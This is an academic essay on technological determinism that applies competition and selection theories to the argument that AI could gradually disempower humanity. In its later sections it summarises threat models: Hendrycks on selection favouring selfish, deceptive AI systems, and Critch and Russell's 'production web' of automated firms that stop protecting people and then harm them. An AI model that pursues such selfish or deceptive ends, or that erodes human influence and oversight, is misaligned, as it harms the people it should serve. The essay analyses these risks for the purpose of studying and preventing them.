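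Belief can therefore make technology look autonomous even where people have a real choice. Competitive pressure is a different problem and needs a different remedy. A good argument might stop managers who replace their staff with AI only because they think everyone has to. But if they do it because a rival would otherwise take their customers, persuading them would mostly affect which managers lose their jobs, not whether staff are replaced.

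### Would people resist gradual disempowerment?

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, applies the constructivist objection to the AI argument. In *Why do we need social singularity*, he criticises several gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, as "essentially technologically deterministic". He says that these scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that would slow it down, and that hardly anyone in them fights back as institutions drift away from the people they serve.

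Jedlička thinks the missing forces start with how people interpret events. People respond to what they think is happening, so a sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will. If a company blames AI for layoffs that bad management caused, the public reaction will depend on whom people hold responsible, not on the real cause. Such beliefs can lead to organised action, and he cites hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data, and the 2023 strike by American screenwriters. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China because their institutions differ. He thinks people are unlikely to lose power without attempting a serious revolt.

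The charge of determinism is mostly mistaken. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes people handing over each task because somebody gains by it, much as Noble's managers gained by doing without the machinist's judgement. Since the argument already accepts that people make these choices, a critic would have to show that enough of them, with enough power, would choose differently.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe corrective feedback, not only reinforcing feedback. They argue that AI could weaken voting, consumer choice and the need for human labour, all of which correct institutions that go wrong. They also discuss revolt, which governments would have less reason to fear if they had automated security forces. Jedlička acknowledges this, but says that Kulveit and colleagues treat conflict only peripherally and assume that such forces would hold off a revolution.

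Whether that assumption is safe depends on timing. A government with a fully automated army might have little to fear from a crowd, but people could rebel long before it had one. Jedlička has found a gap here, because Kulveit and colleagues say much less about that earlier period, or about how scattered complaints might turn into a movement.

His point about different countries is weaker. He suggests that Europe's tradition of workers' rights and social security may help it absorb job losses, and that the Communist Party's control over Chinese society may allow it to restrain AI. But a party could restrain AI and still leave citizens with no influence over how it is used. Kulveit and colleagues could also reply that competition would eventually hurt any country that kept people in jobs AI could do more cheaply, though this reply depends on their account of competition being right.

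History gives some support to both sides. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines from 1830. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Most of the soldiers obeyed, though they often came from similar backgrounds to the Luddites, so human armies protect the public less reliably than Kulveit and colleagues might hope. The Swing rioters achieved more. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose history Jedlička cites, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Jedlička says the direct impact of both movements was often short-lived, and admits that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades.

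Some of the social forces he lists would also speed up disempowerment. He expects workers and companies that depend on AI to form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", and he thinks people who grow attached to AI companions may defend them. Early technical decisions could become very difficult to reverse. He leaves it to later research to determine under what conditions resistance would outweigh all this. His paper gives good reasons to expect a more turbulent path, but that path could still end in disempowerment.

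His most original idea is the "social singularity" of his title, a social upheaval that people bring about because they expect AI to surpass them, possibly before it does. This matters because visible harm may come too late to provoke useful resistance. In the model that Kulveit and colleagues use, wages rise for some time before they collapse, so workers might have little reason to strike until they had lost most of their power to strike. The screenwriters in 2023 struck while the studios still needed scripts, and their contract barred companies from requiring them to use AI to write.

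If enough people act in advance like this, a forecast of disempowerment could help prevent the outcome it predicts. Kulveit and colleagues presumably hope so, since they follow their forecast with proposals for avoiding that outcome.

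## Competition as the missing causal mechanism

Competition may explain how people could make every choice about technology and still produce a result that looks as if nobody chose it, a puzzle that neither Ellul nor the constructivists settled. The American screenwriters could act on a forecast in 2023 because their union negotiated with all the major studios at once. A studio that gave up AI on its own would have had to worry about rivals that kept using it, but the contract bound every studio, so none lost ground to the others by signing it.

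A good answer has to identify something that pushes many people in the same direction, even when they want different things and may not know of one another. It should also explain when the push is strong and when it is weak. Otherwise it would be as hard to test as Ellul's claim that technique is autonomous.

### Markets and momentum

The American economist Robert Heilbroner gave a partial answer in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He started from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. Heilbroner thought that inventions come in a rough order, since engineers had to master steam before electricity and electricity before nuclear power, and that each stage of technology calls for a certain kind of workforce, organised in a certain way. But society also influences which inventions people pursue, so he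 called his view "soft determinism", borrowing the phrase from the psychologist William James. He limited it to the period in which capitalism had set technical change free and governments had barely begun to guide it.

He returned to the subject in *Technological Determinism Revisited* (1994) and explained the connection through markets. When a new machine makes something cheaper to produce, owners buy it to increase their profits, and workers move to wherever the pay is now better. In this way, a machine can change the towns, trades and social classes of a capitalist society without anyone intending or consenting to it. But governments also adopt technology, and they don't do it to sell more cheaply. Soviet planners had abolished private profit, yet they modelled their great steelworks at Magnitogorsk on one in Gary, Indiana. Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International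 System* quotes a 1931 speech in which Stalin justified rapid industrialization by saying that the country was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and would "go under" unless it caught up in ten.

Thomas Hughes, an American historian of technology, offered a different explanation, which he called technological momentum. People can shape a young technical system fairly easily, but it becomes much harder to redirect as it grows and acquires expensive plant, specialised workers, favourable laws and many people whose careers depend on it. In one of his examples, the German chemical company BASF learned to make ammonia at very high pressure, and expanded production enormously for explosives during the First World War. After the war, its engineers applied the same skills to making methanol and then petrol from coal. Cheap oil made the petrol unprofitable, and in December 1933 the Nazi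 government signed a contract with IG Farben, the company that BASF had merged into, guaranteeing a price for the petrol.

Hughes's example resembles Winner's organisations in search of a mission. Momentum explains why people keep a system going, but it gives them just as much reason to obstruct a replacement. A company that has invested in gas lamps will lobby against electric ones. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn that lobbying accounts for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread. If established interests are that powerful, something else must help new technologies spread despite their opposition.

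### Dafoe's theory of selection

Dafoe's answer, military-economic adaptationism, is that economic and military competition between societies limits which technologies they can do without for long. He uses "technology" to mean more than hardware. A railway also needs timetables, engineers, property law and financing, and competition acts on the whole combination.

The theory needs three conditions. Societies must differ in the technologies and institutions they use. These differences must affect how well societies do in war or trade. And the more successful arrangements must last or spread, because the societies that use them conquer others, outgrow them, or are copied by them. If any condition fails, people can keep using whichever technologies and institutions they prefer.

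Few societies have to collapse for competition to shape the rest. Dafoe uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of vicarious selection. An animal that dislikes bitter plants can reject poisonous ones by taste, without having to eat one to learn to avoid it. Similarly, a government that sees a neighbour defeated by better artillery can buy artillery before anyone attacks. Its ministers still debate and vote, but their fear of defeat has already ruled out most of their options.

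Selection also explains why Misa's large-scale studies found constraint where the small-scale ones found choice. Kulveit and colleagues summarise Dafoe as saying that everyone is free to make uncompetitive choices for a while. For example, one king on a continent of 50 kingdoms might ban firearms because he thinks them dishonourable. His choice is real, but if a neighbour conquers his kingdom 40 years later, the whole continent will have firearms.

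The theory also implies that freedom of choice varies. An isolated country, or one much stronger than its neighbours, can keep using methods that would ruin a country surrounded by equals. People also have more choice over details that don't affect wealth or power, such as the shape of bicycles, which cyclists could argue about for 20 years. Dafoe treats his theory as a special case of a broader one, sociotechnical selectionism, which allows for selection by any standard. The constructivists' account of social groups fits cases where customers' tastes decide which designs survive, while military strength matters more where armies decide.

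Competition selects what wins, even if it makes nobody happier, so even the survivors of an arms race can end up worse off. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) models this for schooling. People invest in education to keep up with technology and with one another, and under some conditions in the model, their efforts increase inequality and lower welfare. Half of the population ends up with wages too low to pay for the education they bought. The paper compares this to technology companies racing to make their chatbots more intelligent.

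### Competition in Ellul and Mumford

Ellul described this pressure in *The Technological Society*. In his discussion of automatism, he argues that someone who insists on traditional or moral means will lose to "a power against which there is no efficacious defense", while someone who accepts the technical means will win, but only by submitting to technique. Ellul also named commerce and war among the forces that carried technique to countries outside Europe.

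Mumford made the point about governments. He thought that armies had carried the model of the megamachine from one ancient culture to another. In *The Pentagon of Power*, he argued that the United States had built a megamachine of its own to defeat Hitler's, with the atomic bomb project at its centre, and had kept it after the war to face the Soviet one. He thought the victors had taken on the faults of the enemy they defeated.

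These passages meet the test for an anticipation. Dafoe was also not the first to turn the idea into a theory. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz had written in 1979 about evolutionary pressure on states, and Charles Tilly had explained the growth of European states largely by their preparations for war.

Dafoe's main addition was to make the claim conditional on competition. In Ellul's account, anyone who refuses a technology always loses to efficiency in general. In Dafoe's, people lose to particular rivals in contests where a particular technology gives an advantage, and without rivals they may not lose at all. Dafoe could therefore accept the constructivists' case studies, which are hard to reconcile with Ellul's automatism. Ellul also thought that attempts to control technique only extended it, but if competition is the cause, an agreement that reduces competition should give people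 back some of their freedom to choose.

### How fast selection works

A small calculation shows how strong the pressure has to be. Suppose the output of countries that adopt a method grows faster than the output of the others by a constant rate *s* a year, and let *p* be the adopters' share of the total. The odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), are simply the adopters' output divided by everyone else's. The logarithm of the odds rises by *s* every year:

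ln[*p*(t)/(1 − *p*(t))] = ln[*p*(0)/(1 − *p*(0))] + *s*t

As the adopters' share of output rises from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, the odds rise from 1/99 to 99, and the log-odds rise by twice the natural logarithm of 99, or about 9.19. With an annual advantage of *s*, this takes 9.19/*s* years, which is about 306 years if the advantage is 3 per cent and 31 years if it is 30 per cent.

The adopters' share grows slowly at first. With a 3 per cent advantage, they need 80 years to go from 1 per cent of output to 10 per cent, and for most of that time a sceptic could point out that almost everyone was doing well without the new method. When they account for half of output, their share rises by about three-quarters of a percentage point a year.

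Now suppose that a tax removes the whole advantage once adopters reach 20 per cent. Then *s* is zero, so adopters no longer outgrow the rest, and their share stays at 20 per cent for as long as the tax lasts. The tax stops the method from spreading without banning it. A treaty that limits how far each country may use the method could have the same effect.

But one country that stays outside the treaty can restart the process. If it has 1 per cent of world output and a 3 per cent advantage, it would need about 153 years to reach half, so the other countries could ignore it for generations. With a 30 per cent advantage, it would need only 15 years. An outsider that starts with 20 per cent of world output would reach half in about 46 years with a 3 per cent advantage and in less than five with a 30 per cent advantage. Whether a treaty needs every country to sign therefore depends on how large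 the outsiders are and how much they gain by staying out.

The calculation is also a problem for any theory that relies on growth alone. Advantages of 30 per cent a year are rare between countries, and at 3 per cent most technologies would be obsolete before they had spread. Railways and telephones spread much faster than that, mainly because people copied them. Vicarious selection must therefore account for most of the spread, and it depends on what leaders believe about their rivals, which can be wrong. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union had a large lead in long-range missiles. The United States was rapidly expanding its own force when satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only a handful.

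### Japan under foreign threat

Japan after 1853 is a clear example of a government copying its rivals to avoid defeat. For over two centuries the Tokugawa shoguns had strictly limited contact with foreigners. In 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry, including two steam warships, sailed into the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, to demand that Japan open its ports. Japan then signed treaties with the United States and European powers that kept its tariffs low and exempted foreigners from Japanese courts.

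Some of the strongest opponents of these concessions came from the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū. British ships bombarded Satsuma's capital in 1863, and a combined Western fleet destroyed Chōshū's coastal guns the next year. The leaders of both domains concluded that they could not expel the foreigners with the weapons they had. They bought Western guns and ships, and in 1868 they led the overthrow of the shogunate in the name of Emperor Meiji.

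The new government's slogan was "rich country, strong army". It abolished the domains in 1871, opened the first railway in 1872 and introduced conscription in 1873. It also sent about half of its leading ministers abroad for nearly two years to study Western institutions. Most of its leaders were samurai, the hereditary warrior class, yet in 1876 they ended the samurai's stipends and their right to wear swords in public. When samurai in Satsuma rebelled the following year, a largely conscript army defeated them. Japan beat China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, and by 1911 it had ended the unequal treaties.

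Heilbroner's markets explain little of this, since the government took the first steps, and momentum would have favoured the samurai. Foreign threat explains why men abolished the privileges of their own class, but it does not explain everything, because China faced the same powers. China had lost a war to Britain in 1842, long before Perry reached Japan, and it also bought guns and steamships. Yet in 1877 Chinese officials bought the country's first working railway, a short foreign-built line near Shanghai, and tore it up. So a foreign threat gives a government a reason to adopt new technology, but the government must also be able to overcome the people at home who would lose from it.

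### Two centuries of evidence

Milner and Solstad tested whether this pattern holds more generally. They start with a simple model of a government deciding how far to support a new technology. Consumers want the technology, established firms want the government to block it, and both offer the government something in return, such as votes or money. Afterwards the country may get into a dispute with another. If one side is much stronger, the weaker one backs down. If they are fairly equal, both stand firm and either could win.

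Technology makes a country stronger, but in the model this helps only when it changes the result of a dispute. When a few countries are far more powerful than the rest, most disputes have an obvious winner and a slightly more modern economy changes few results, so the government may as well please the established firms. When power is spread more evenly, a modest improvement can decide many more disputes. The firms also have less reason to resist modernization, because they too would suffer if the country lost.

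To test this, Milner and Solstad collected data on 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in about 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They measured the annual growth in units per person and stopped counting a technology once it became outdated, so that a country replacing telegrams with telephones would not appear to be falling behind. They measured the distribution of power with an index of how unequally countries share the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel production. The index is 0 if all countries are equally powerful and 1 if one country has all the power. It ranged from 0.22 to 0.42 over the period.

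Countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated. At the average level of concentration, use of the 20 technologies grew by 4.26 per cent a year. When concentration was one standard deviation lower, it grew by 5.6 per cent, nearly a third faster. This effect was larger than those of war, civil war or a comparable change in how democratic a country was. The effect was about 20 per cent larger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which would be of little use in a conflict. One would expect this if governments were adopting technology partly to protect themselves.

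The main analysis has 82,567 observations, but that number overstates the evidence because the index of concentration has only one value for the whole world each year. When Milner and Solstad averaged adoption across all countries, leaving 188 yearly observations, concentration alone accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation between years. They also found that changes in concentration helped to predict later adoption, while changes in adoption did not help to predict later concentration. They acknowledge that this can't establish cause and effect, and that over longer periods each probably influences the other.

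The politicians' reasons are easier to see in Sweden. For more than 25 years its parliament had debated and rejected public money for railways, and private schemes had failed. Large landowners feared the political effects of industry, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, the same parliament decided to pay for main lines. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications, and a navy colonel planned the routes with defence in mind. The military uses of railways had been common knowledge for years, but defence now seemed more urgent. By the early 1870s, Sweden was spending almost 15 per cent of government revenue on building railways.

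The results support Dafoe's theory but also limit how much it can explain. The same estimate implies that adoption would still grow by about 2.9 per cent a year even if concentration were one standard deviation above average. Countries kept adopting technology when they had less to fear, presumably because people wanted telephones and electric light. Competition seems to have sped up a process that would have continued without it, at least for technologies that most people wanted.

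### The same mechanism in the argument about AI

Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to companies and states. A company that kept strict human oversight would make slower decisions than rivals that left more to AI, and might eventually be unable to compete. A country that relied on people for its defence, economy and regulation would fall behind countries that gave AI more power. Like the outsider in the calculation, a few countries could undo the others' restraint. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence.

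In their account, the same rivalry led states to grant schooling and political rights when they needed workers and soldiers. Competition does not inherently help or harm people, and it could harm them if machines took over both roles.

*Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2024) develops this idea into a theory of states. In the passages that Kulveit and colleagues quote, it argues that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people", and that even a seemingly beneficial invention can reduce well-being if it makes unequal societies more competitive. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) describes a model that applies similar reasoning to early states. In this model, monarchies tended to arise where the main military technology favoured looters, such as raiders on horseback, while other technologies gave producers the advantage.

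If MacInnes and colleagues are right, a free society lasts only as long as it can compete with its rivals, however strongly its citizens believe in it. None of the earlier critics made this argument. Ellul thought technique damaged people wherever it spread, and Mumford thought a democratic kind of technology was possible but expected people to choose it for moral reasons.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) describes competition among AI systems themselves. He applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits help them leave more copies. AI systems could meet all three, since developers make many versions and build new ones on the most successful. Hendrycks expects this to favour selfish systems and thinks it could lead to human extinction.

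One objection is that developers choose which systems to copy, just as farmers choose which animals to breed, and farmers have mostly produced docile animals. Hendrycks's argument therefore works only if developers are themselves under competitive pressure, so that a company that rejected a profitable but deceptive system would lose customers to one that kept it. His argument is strongest when combined with the one about companies.

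*TASRA*, Critch and Russell's (2023) classification of large-scale risks from AI, describes a hypothetical "production web" of companies. The companies automate their management to work faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because deals go through more quickly. In time they can supply one another with everything they need, so they no longer have any commercial reason to protect people, and eventually do them serious harm. People see the change coming but can't agree on when to slow it down or by how much.

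The preference for automated partners makes the advantage of automation grow as it spreads. Suppose an automated company grows faster than its rivals by 2 percentage points a year, plus a tenth of a point for every 1 per cent of the economy that is automated. Its advantage is 2.1 points when 1 per cent of the economy is automated and 7 points when half is. A tax of 2.1 per cent would have stopped the spread of automation at the start but would only slow it later. By then, a company that went back to human managers would also lose some of its trading partners.

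In 2024 Andrew Critch estimated a 50 per cent chance, on top of other AI risks, that people would gradually hand over control to AI in a way that led to human extinction. He put most of that probability on the handover happening between 2030 and 2040. The estimate is his personal judgement, and the production web story doesn't include growth rates that would support it.

In a less drastic version, nobody has to lose any property. Kulveit and colleagues mention an example from Beren Millidge (2025). English aristocrats held most of the country's wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Industry grew faster than farm rents, so the aristocrats' share of the nation's wealth shrank even as their estates prospered. People living on investments that grow more slowly than the AI economy could lose influence in the same way.

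### Where competition is weak

Some of the earlier cases involved very little competition. Australia's Department of Human Services had no rival that would have taken over welfare claims if it had kept checking payslips by hand. American power companies are mostly local monopolies, and the Air Force paid for the machine tools of the contractors in Noble's study. Military-economic adaptationism explains none of these decisions well, though reverse adaptation and ordinary self-interest explain a good deal.

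Large companies with few competitors also have some freedom. Milner and Solstad cite research that found industries adopt new technology faster when their biggest companies have smaller market shares. A dominant company could therefore keep people in important jobs for longer than a small one struggling to survive. But its managers might prefer to use that freedom the way Noble's managers did.

States can also agree to hold back. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology despite their rivalry. Milner and Solstad think such collusion is easier when power is concentrated in a few countries. They add that their theory may apply less well to cutting-edge technology that countries try to keep from each other, such as the equipment used to make computer chips. Since advanced AI depends on those chips, a few governments might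 be able to slow its spread, though they would probably find it harder to slow their own development of it.

Competition doesn't always push societies towards the same form. *War interaction capacity and the structures of state systems* argues that it produces larger but more decentralised empires in low-density systems of states, and larger but more centralised states in high-density ones. It also questions Tilly's account, arguing that rulers try to extract as much as they can whether or not they have foreign enemies. In *Institutional selection in international relations*, Spruyt (1994) argued that Europe's territorial states had competitive advantages over rival forms such as leagues of trading cities. For example, territorial states standardised weights and measures and could wage war more effectively. But he thought they also prevailed because they found it easier to deal with one another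 than with a league that had no clear borders. A form's success therefore depended partly on whether other states accepted it, and governments can change what they accept.

Explaining adoption by competition can also become circular, because it is easy to look back at a victory, credit the winner's technology and conclude that everyone else had to copy it. Walton warns that military historians can slip into this determinism without noticing. To avoid it, a historian has to measure the advantage separately from the outcome, as Milner and Solstad tried to do by measuring the distribution of power before the adoption it was supposed to explain. The forecasts about AI face the same difficulty, because nobody has yet measured how much faster a company grows when it removes human oversight. For some work it may grow more slowly, if customers leave or mistakes go uncorrected.

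Reducing competition would also have drawbacks. People whom one state treats badly can sometimes move to a rival. A single world authority could remove the advantage of abandoning human workers, and no outsider would be left to restart the competition. But if that authority stopped serving its citizens, they would have nowhere else to move, and no rival would outgrow it.

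## Predictions that later history contradicted

Ellul thought "a world-wide totalitarian dictatorship" might be the only way to reach the future that scientists were promising. At the end of the English edition of *The Technological Society*, he discussed forecasts for the year 2000 by American and Soviet scientists, which the French weekly *L'Express* had printed in 1960. The scientists expected routine trips to the moon, synthetic food, four times as many people and no disease or famine. Ellul saw no other way to handle the unemployment that automation would cause and to impose the control over births and daily life that such a world would require.

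By 2000 there was no such dictatorship, but most of the advances that were supposed to require it had not arrived either, so events never really tested this forecast. In his foreword to the same edition, Ellul added that he was describing what would probably happen unless a general war, an act of God or enough people determined to defend their freedom changed it. A defender can therefore always attribute a failed prediction to people defending their freedom. But Ellul made no such allowance for Marx. In *Perspectives on Our Age*, interviews first published in 1981, he recalls noticing that many of Marx's predictions about capitalism had not come true. It seems fair to judge Ellul, Mumford and Winner by the same standard.

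### Planning states and giant machines

In *The Technological Society*, Ellul argued that planned economies would outperform free ones, that a plan needs compulsion to work, and that it was utopian to expect both technical progress and decentralisation. He wrote that even a firmly liberal and democratic state "cannot do otherwise than become totalitarian", meaning that it would absorb its citizens' whole lives, with or without terror.

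Jacques Ellul still predicted that factories and companies would keep getting bigger in *The Technological System*, published in French in 1977 and in English in 1980. Drawing on the technology expert Georges Seurat, he reasoned that one new machine produced as much as two old ones and cost less to buy and run. He dismissed "the unwarranted assumption that everything would shrink because certain devices are now so tiny". Apple, Commodore and Tandy all began selling ready-made personal computers in 1977.

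Planning fared badly after that. The Soviet Union, the largest planned economy, broke up in 1991 after years of slow growth. The United States began deregulating air fares in 1978 and broke up AT&T's telephone monopoly in 1984. France closed its planning commission in 2006, and when it revived the name in 2020, the new office could only give advice. Even heavy industry did not follow Seurat's rule. Nucor, now the largest American steelmaker, took business from the giant mills by melting scrap in much smaller plants.

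A defender of Ellul could reply that governments stopped planning their economies but kept growing. French public spending has risen from about a third of national output in 1960 to more than half. Truth and Power similarly notes that states have lost some control over the goods, money and people crossing their borders, but have gained stronger armies and more effective tools of surveillance and repression. This supports Ellul's claim that states would be powerful but not his reason for it, since he had tied their power to central direction of the economy, which most of them gave up.

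Computing has become concentrated again. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply over 60 per cent of the world's cloud computing, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips on which AI systems run. Winner anticipated this better than Ellul did. In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), written when enthusiasts expected computers to spread power more evenly, he predicted that they would mostly benefit organisations that were already powerful. Technique produced both the personal computer and the data centre, so it does not always centralise. Small steel furnaces can compete with large ones, but AI models are very expensive to train and very cheap to copy, which favours large companies.

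Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on Ellul's forecast, because people could lose influence to thousands of competing companies as easily as to one ministry. But the reasons planning failed matter for their argument. Soviet planners relied on factory managers for information, and the managers hid spare capacity to get easier targets. Communist governments also relied on people to enforce their orders. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German forces waiting nearby held back. AI systems that reported accurately from every factory, and security machines that obeyed every command, would remove both weaknesses. The Soviet collapse is therefore poor evidence about a state that could do without human managers and police.

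### Whether people build everything they can

In May 1960 the French politician Jacques Soustelle said of the atomic bomb, "Since it was possible, it was necessary." Ellul called this a master phrase for all technical evolution. As a forecast, it means that people will build whatever they can build.

Mumford's version in *The Pentagon of Power* was weaker. He described people as feeling a duty to accept each novelty merely because somebody offers it, and compared that duty to a primitive taboo, which people can break. Winner also allowed that people could refuse. He wrote that they had accepted the disruptions of technology as inevitable "simply because no one bothered to ask" whether there were other possibilities.

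In 1971 the US Congress debated whether to keep funding Boeing's planned supersonic airliner. Twenty-six airlines had reserved 122 of the planes, and supporters warned that the Anglo-French Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144 would otherwise take the market. Opponents objected to the cost, the sonic booms and possible harm to the ozone layer. On 24 March the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding. The rival aircraft had little commercial success. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the Tu-144 carried passengers for seven months, while Boeing sold more than 1,500 of its slower 747s.

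The idea still has supporters, and in June 2025 President Trump ordered the repeal of a 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over American land. Someone who believes Soustelle could therefore call the episode a delay, but hardly anything could refute a forecast that allows for delays of more than fifty years.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a harder test because they already worked and sold well. They were cheap and safe to handle, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. Its members have since phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers.

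The Montreal Protocol dealt directly with competition by barring members from trading ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined. Rich members later set up a fund to help poorer ones switch. DuPont, the largest producer, dropped its opposition when it expected to sell substitutes. Some factories still violated the ban. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

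Part of this history fits what Ellul called self-augmentation, in which one technical solution creates a need for the next. Chemists replaced one technique with another, and one group of substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons, proved to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too. The history is still at odds with Soustelle's remark, because companies know how to make CFCs but have almost entirely stopped making them.

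Germany gave up nuclear power, which was harder to replace. Its reactors supplied more than a fifth of its electricity in 2010. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, the government closed eight of them almost at once and set dates for the rest, and the last three shut in April 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the policy cost the country several billion dollars a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution, because coal plants replaced much of the lost power. But Germany could import electricity from its neighbours, and higher power prices did not expose it to invasion. Other countries may reverse such a decision, as Belgium did in 2025 when it repealed its 2003 law to phase out nuclear power.

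### Did anyone give up a technology that mattered?

The supersonic airliner would probably have lost money, and CFCs had good substitutes. If people give up only technologies like these, competition still determines everything important, and there would be little hope of restraining AI development, because the expected gains are large.

In *Paths Untaken* (2022), AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues that people have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of "strategically promising" technologies that many at the time thought inevitable. His preliminary list had about 160 candidates, though he cautioned that many needed much more analysis.

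A technology can seem promising and then disappoint, as the supersonic airliner did. The reason people abandoned a technology can also be unclear. Electric cars lost to petrol cars about a century ago. The reason may have been a culture that regarded petrol engines as more manly, or it may have been the batteries of the time, which stored far less energy than a tank of petrol. If the batteries were the reason, the case is not evidence of restraint.

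Nuclear weapons are better evidence for Maas's view, since few inventions offer a greater military advantage. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them during the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Sweden abandoned a serious programme in the 1960s, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs around 1990.

However, circumstances made most of these decisions easier. West Germany and Japan could rely on an American promise of protection. South Africa's government saw the threat on its borders receding as Cuban troops left Angola, and it was preparing to negotiate an end to white rule. So countries have gone without a very valuable technology, but usually when an ally, a treaty or a change in the threat made up for much of what they lost.

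Treating every refusal as proof that the technology had little to offer would go too far, because then no case could count against the power of competition. In *No True Scotland* (2026), part of a series of essays on how differently technology might have developed, Maas warns against similarly dismissing awkward examples because the societies were not "true" technological civilisations.

Maas considers several definitions of such a civilisation and finds problems in each. If historians count only societies with roads, stone monuments and standing armies, they can't then claim to have discovered that all civilisations developed these things. Cahokia, in North America, became a complex and dominant hierarchical society without writing. A definition based on survival introduces survivorship bias, and the physical record is biased too. In the second century the Kushan empire built wooden towers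 more than 400 feet high in what is now Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them down entirely. Maas writes that he has already answered the objection that all such differences involved frivolous technologies or obvious dead ends.

Maas's examples are good evidence that complex societies can follow different technical paths, but weaker evidence that a modern state could refuse a technology its rivals use, since Cahokia had no literate neighbours to compete with when it went without writing. Maas accepts that recent societies closer to our own are more informative. To settle the matter, researchers would have to measure advantage separately from outcome, as Milner and Solstad tried to do, for technologies that people gave up as well as those they adopted.

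Governments also face a different kind of decision with AI. Congress could stop the airliner by refusing to fund it, a few dozen companies made nearly all the CFCs, and inspectors can count reactors. Companies and public offices will hand tasks over to AI one at a time, and each handover will look like an ordinary purchase, so no legislature is likely to vote on whether to hand over society as a whole. The precedents are more useful for particular applications, such as weapons that fire without human approval, where a treaty could define what it forbids.

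### Elections without choices

Mumford warned in his 1964 essay that unless society changed course, any remaining autonomy would disappear or survive only as a plaything, "like national balloting for already chosen leaders in totalitarian countries". A year later, Ellul's *Political Illusion* argued that voters had already lost the power to decide.

The number of democracies then more than doubled, from roughly 40 in the early 1970s to over 90 in the 2010s. Portugal, Greece and Spain began to hold free elections, followed by most of Latin America and Eastern Europe. More recently the trend has reversed. V-Dem, a Swedish research project that rates political systems, counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies at the end of 2024. By its measure, the average person's level of democracy had fallen back to that of 1985. There were still about twice as many democracies as when Mumford wrote.

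Counting elections is a weak test of Ellul's claim, because he expected democratic forms to survive. A better test is whether voters can make a government do what its experts advise against. In 2016 British voters chose to leave the European Union although the great majority of economists thought it would make the country poorer, and the government carried out their decision. In Germany, Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the nuclear plants in 2010 and reversed itself within months. Public opinion had hardened against nuclear power and the Greens had won control of the state of Baden-Württemberg, while physicists' views of German reactors had not changed.

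In a 2014 study, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with US federal policy on 1,779 questions. After accounting for the wishes of the rich and of organised interests, they found that average citizens had almost no influence of their own. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans wanted the same thing on about nine in ten questions, which makes their influence difficult to separate. If Gilens and Page are right, power belongs to people with money, whereas Ellul thought it belonged to technicians.

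Democracy has recently lost ground, as Ellul and Mumford feared, but Ellul's explanation doesn't fit this decline either. Elected politicians have led much of it by taking control of courts and broadcasters. In Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed several central bank governors because they would not keep interest rates as low as he wanted, which is nearly the opposite of rule by experts.

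This record offers only limited reassurance about AI. When voters overruled experts in these cases, their governments still needed their taxes, and human officials carried out the policy. Many British civil servants disliked leaving the European Union, but they drafted the laws for it because they believed voters were entitled to decide. An AI system would defer to voters in the same way only if the people who built or controlled it wanted it to.

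### Comfort and sameness

Mumford and Ellul thought technology would harm people's independence. The bribe Mumford described consisted of real goods, and Ellul wrote near the end of *The Technological Society* that people would be "rewarded with everything our hearts ever desired". Readers often remember the critics of technology as predicting misery, a forecast that would have failed, since world life expectancy has risen from about 46 years in 1950 to about 73, and average income has more than quadrupled. But figures on health and income don't test their main claim, which was about independence.

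Ellul expected the world's civilisations to become alike as they all organised themselves around the same methods. Airports, factories and office software are indeed much the same everywhere, and many small languages are dying out.

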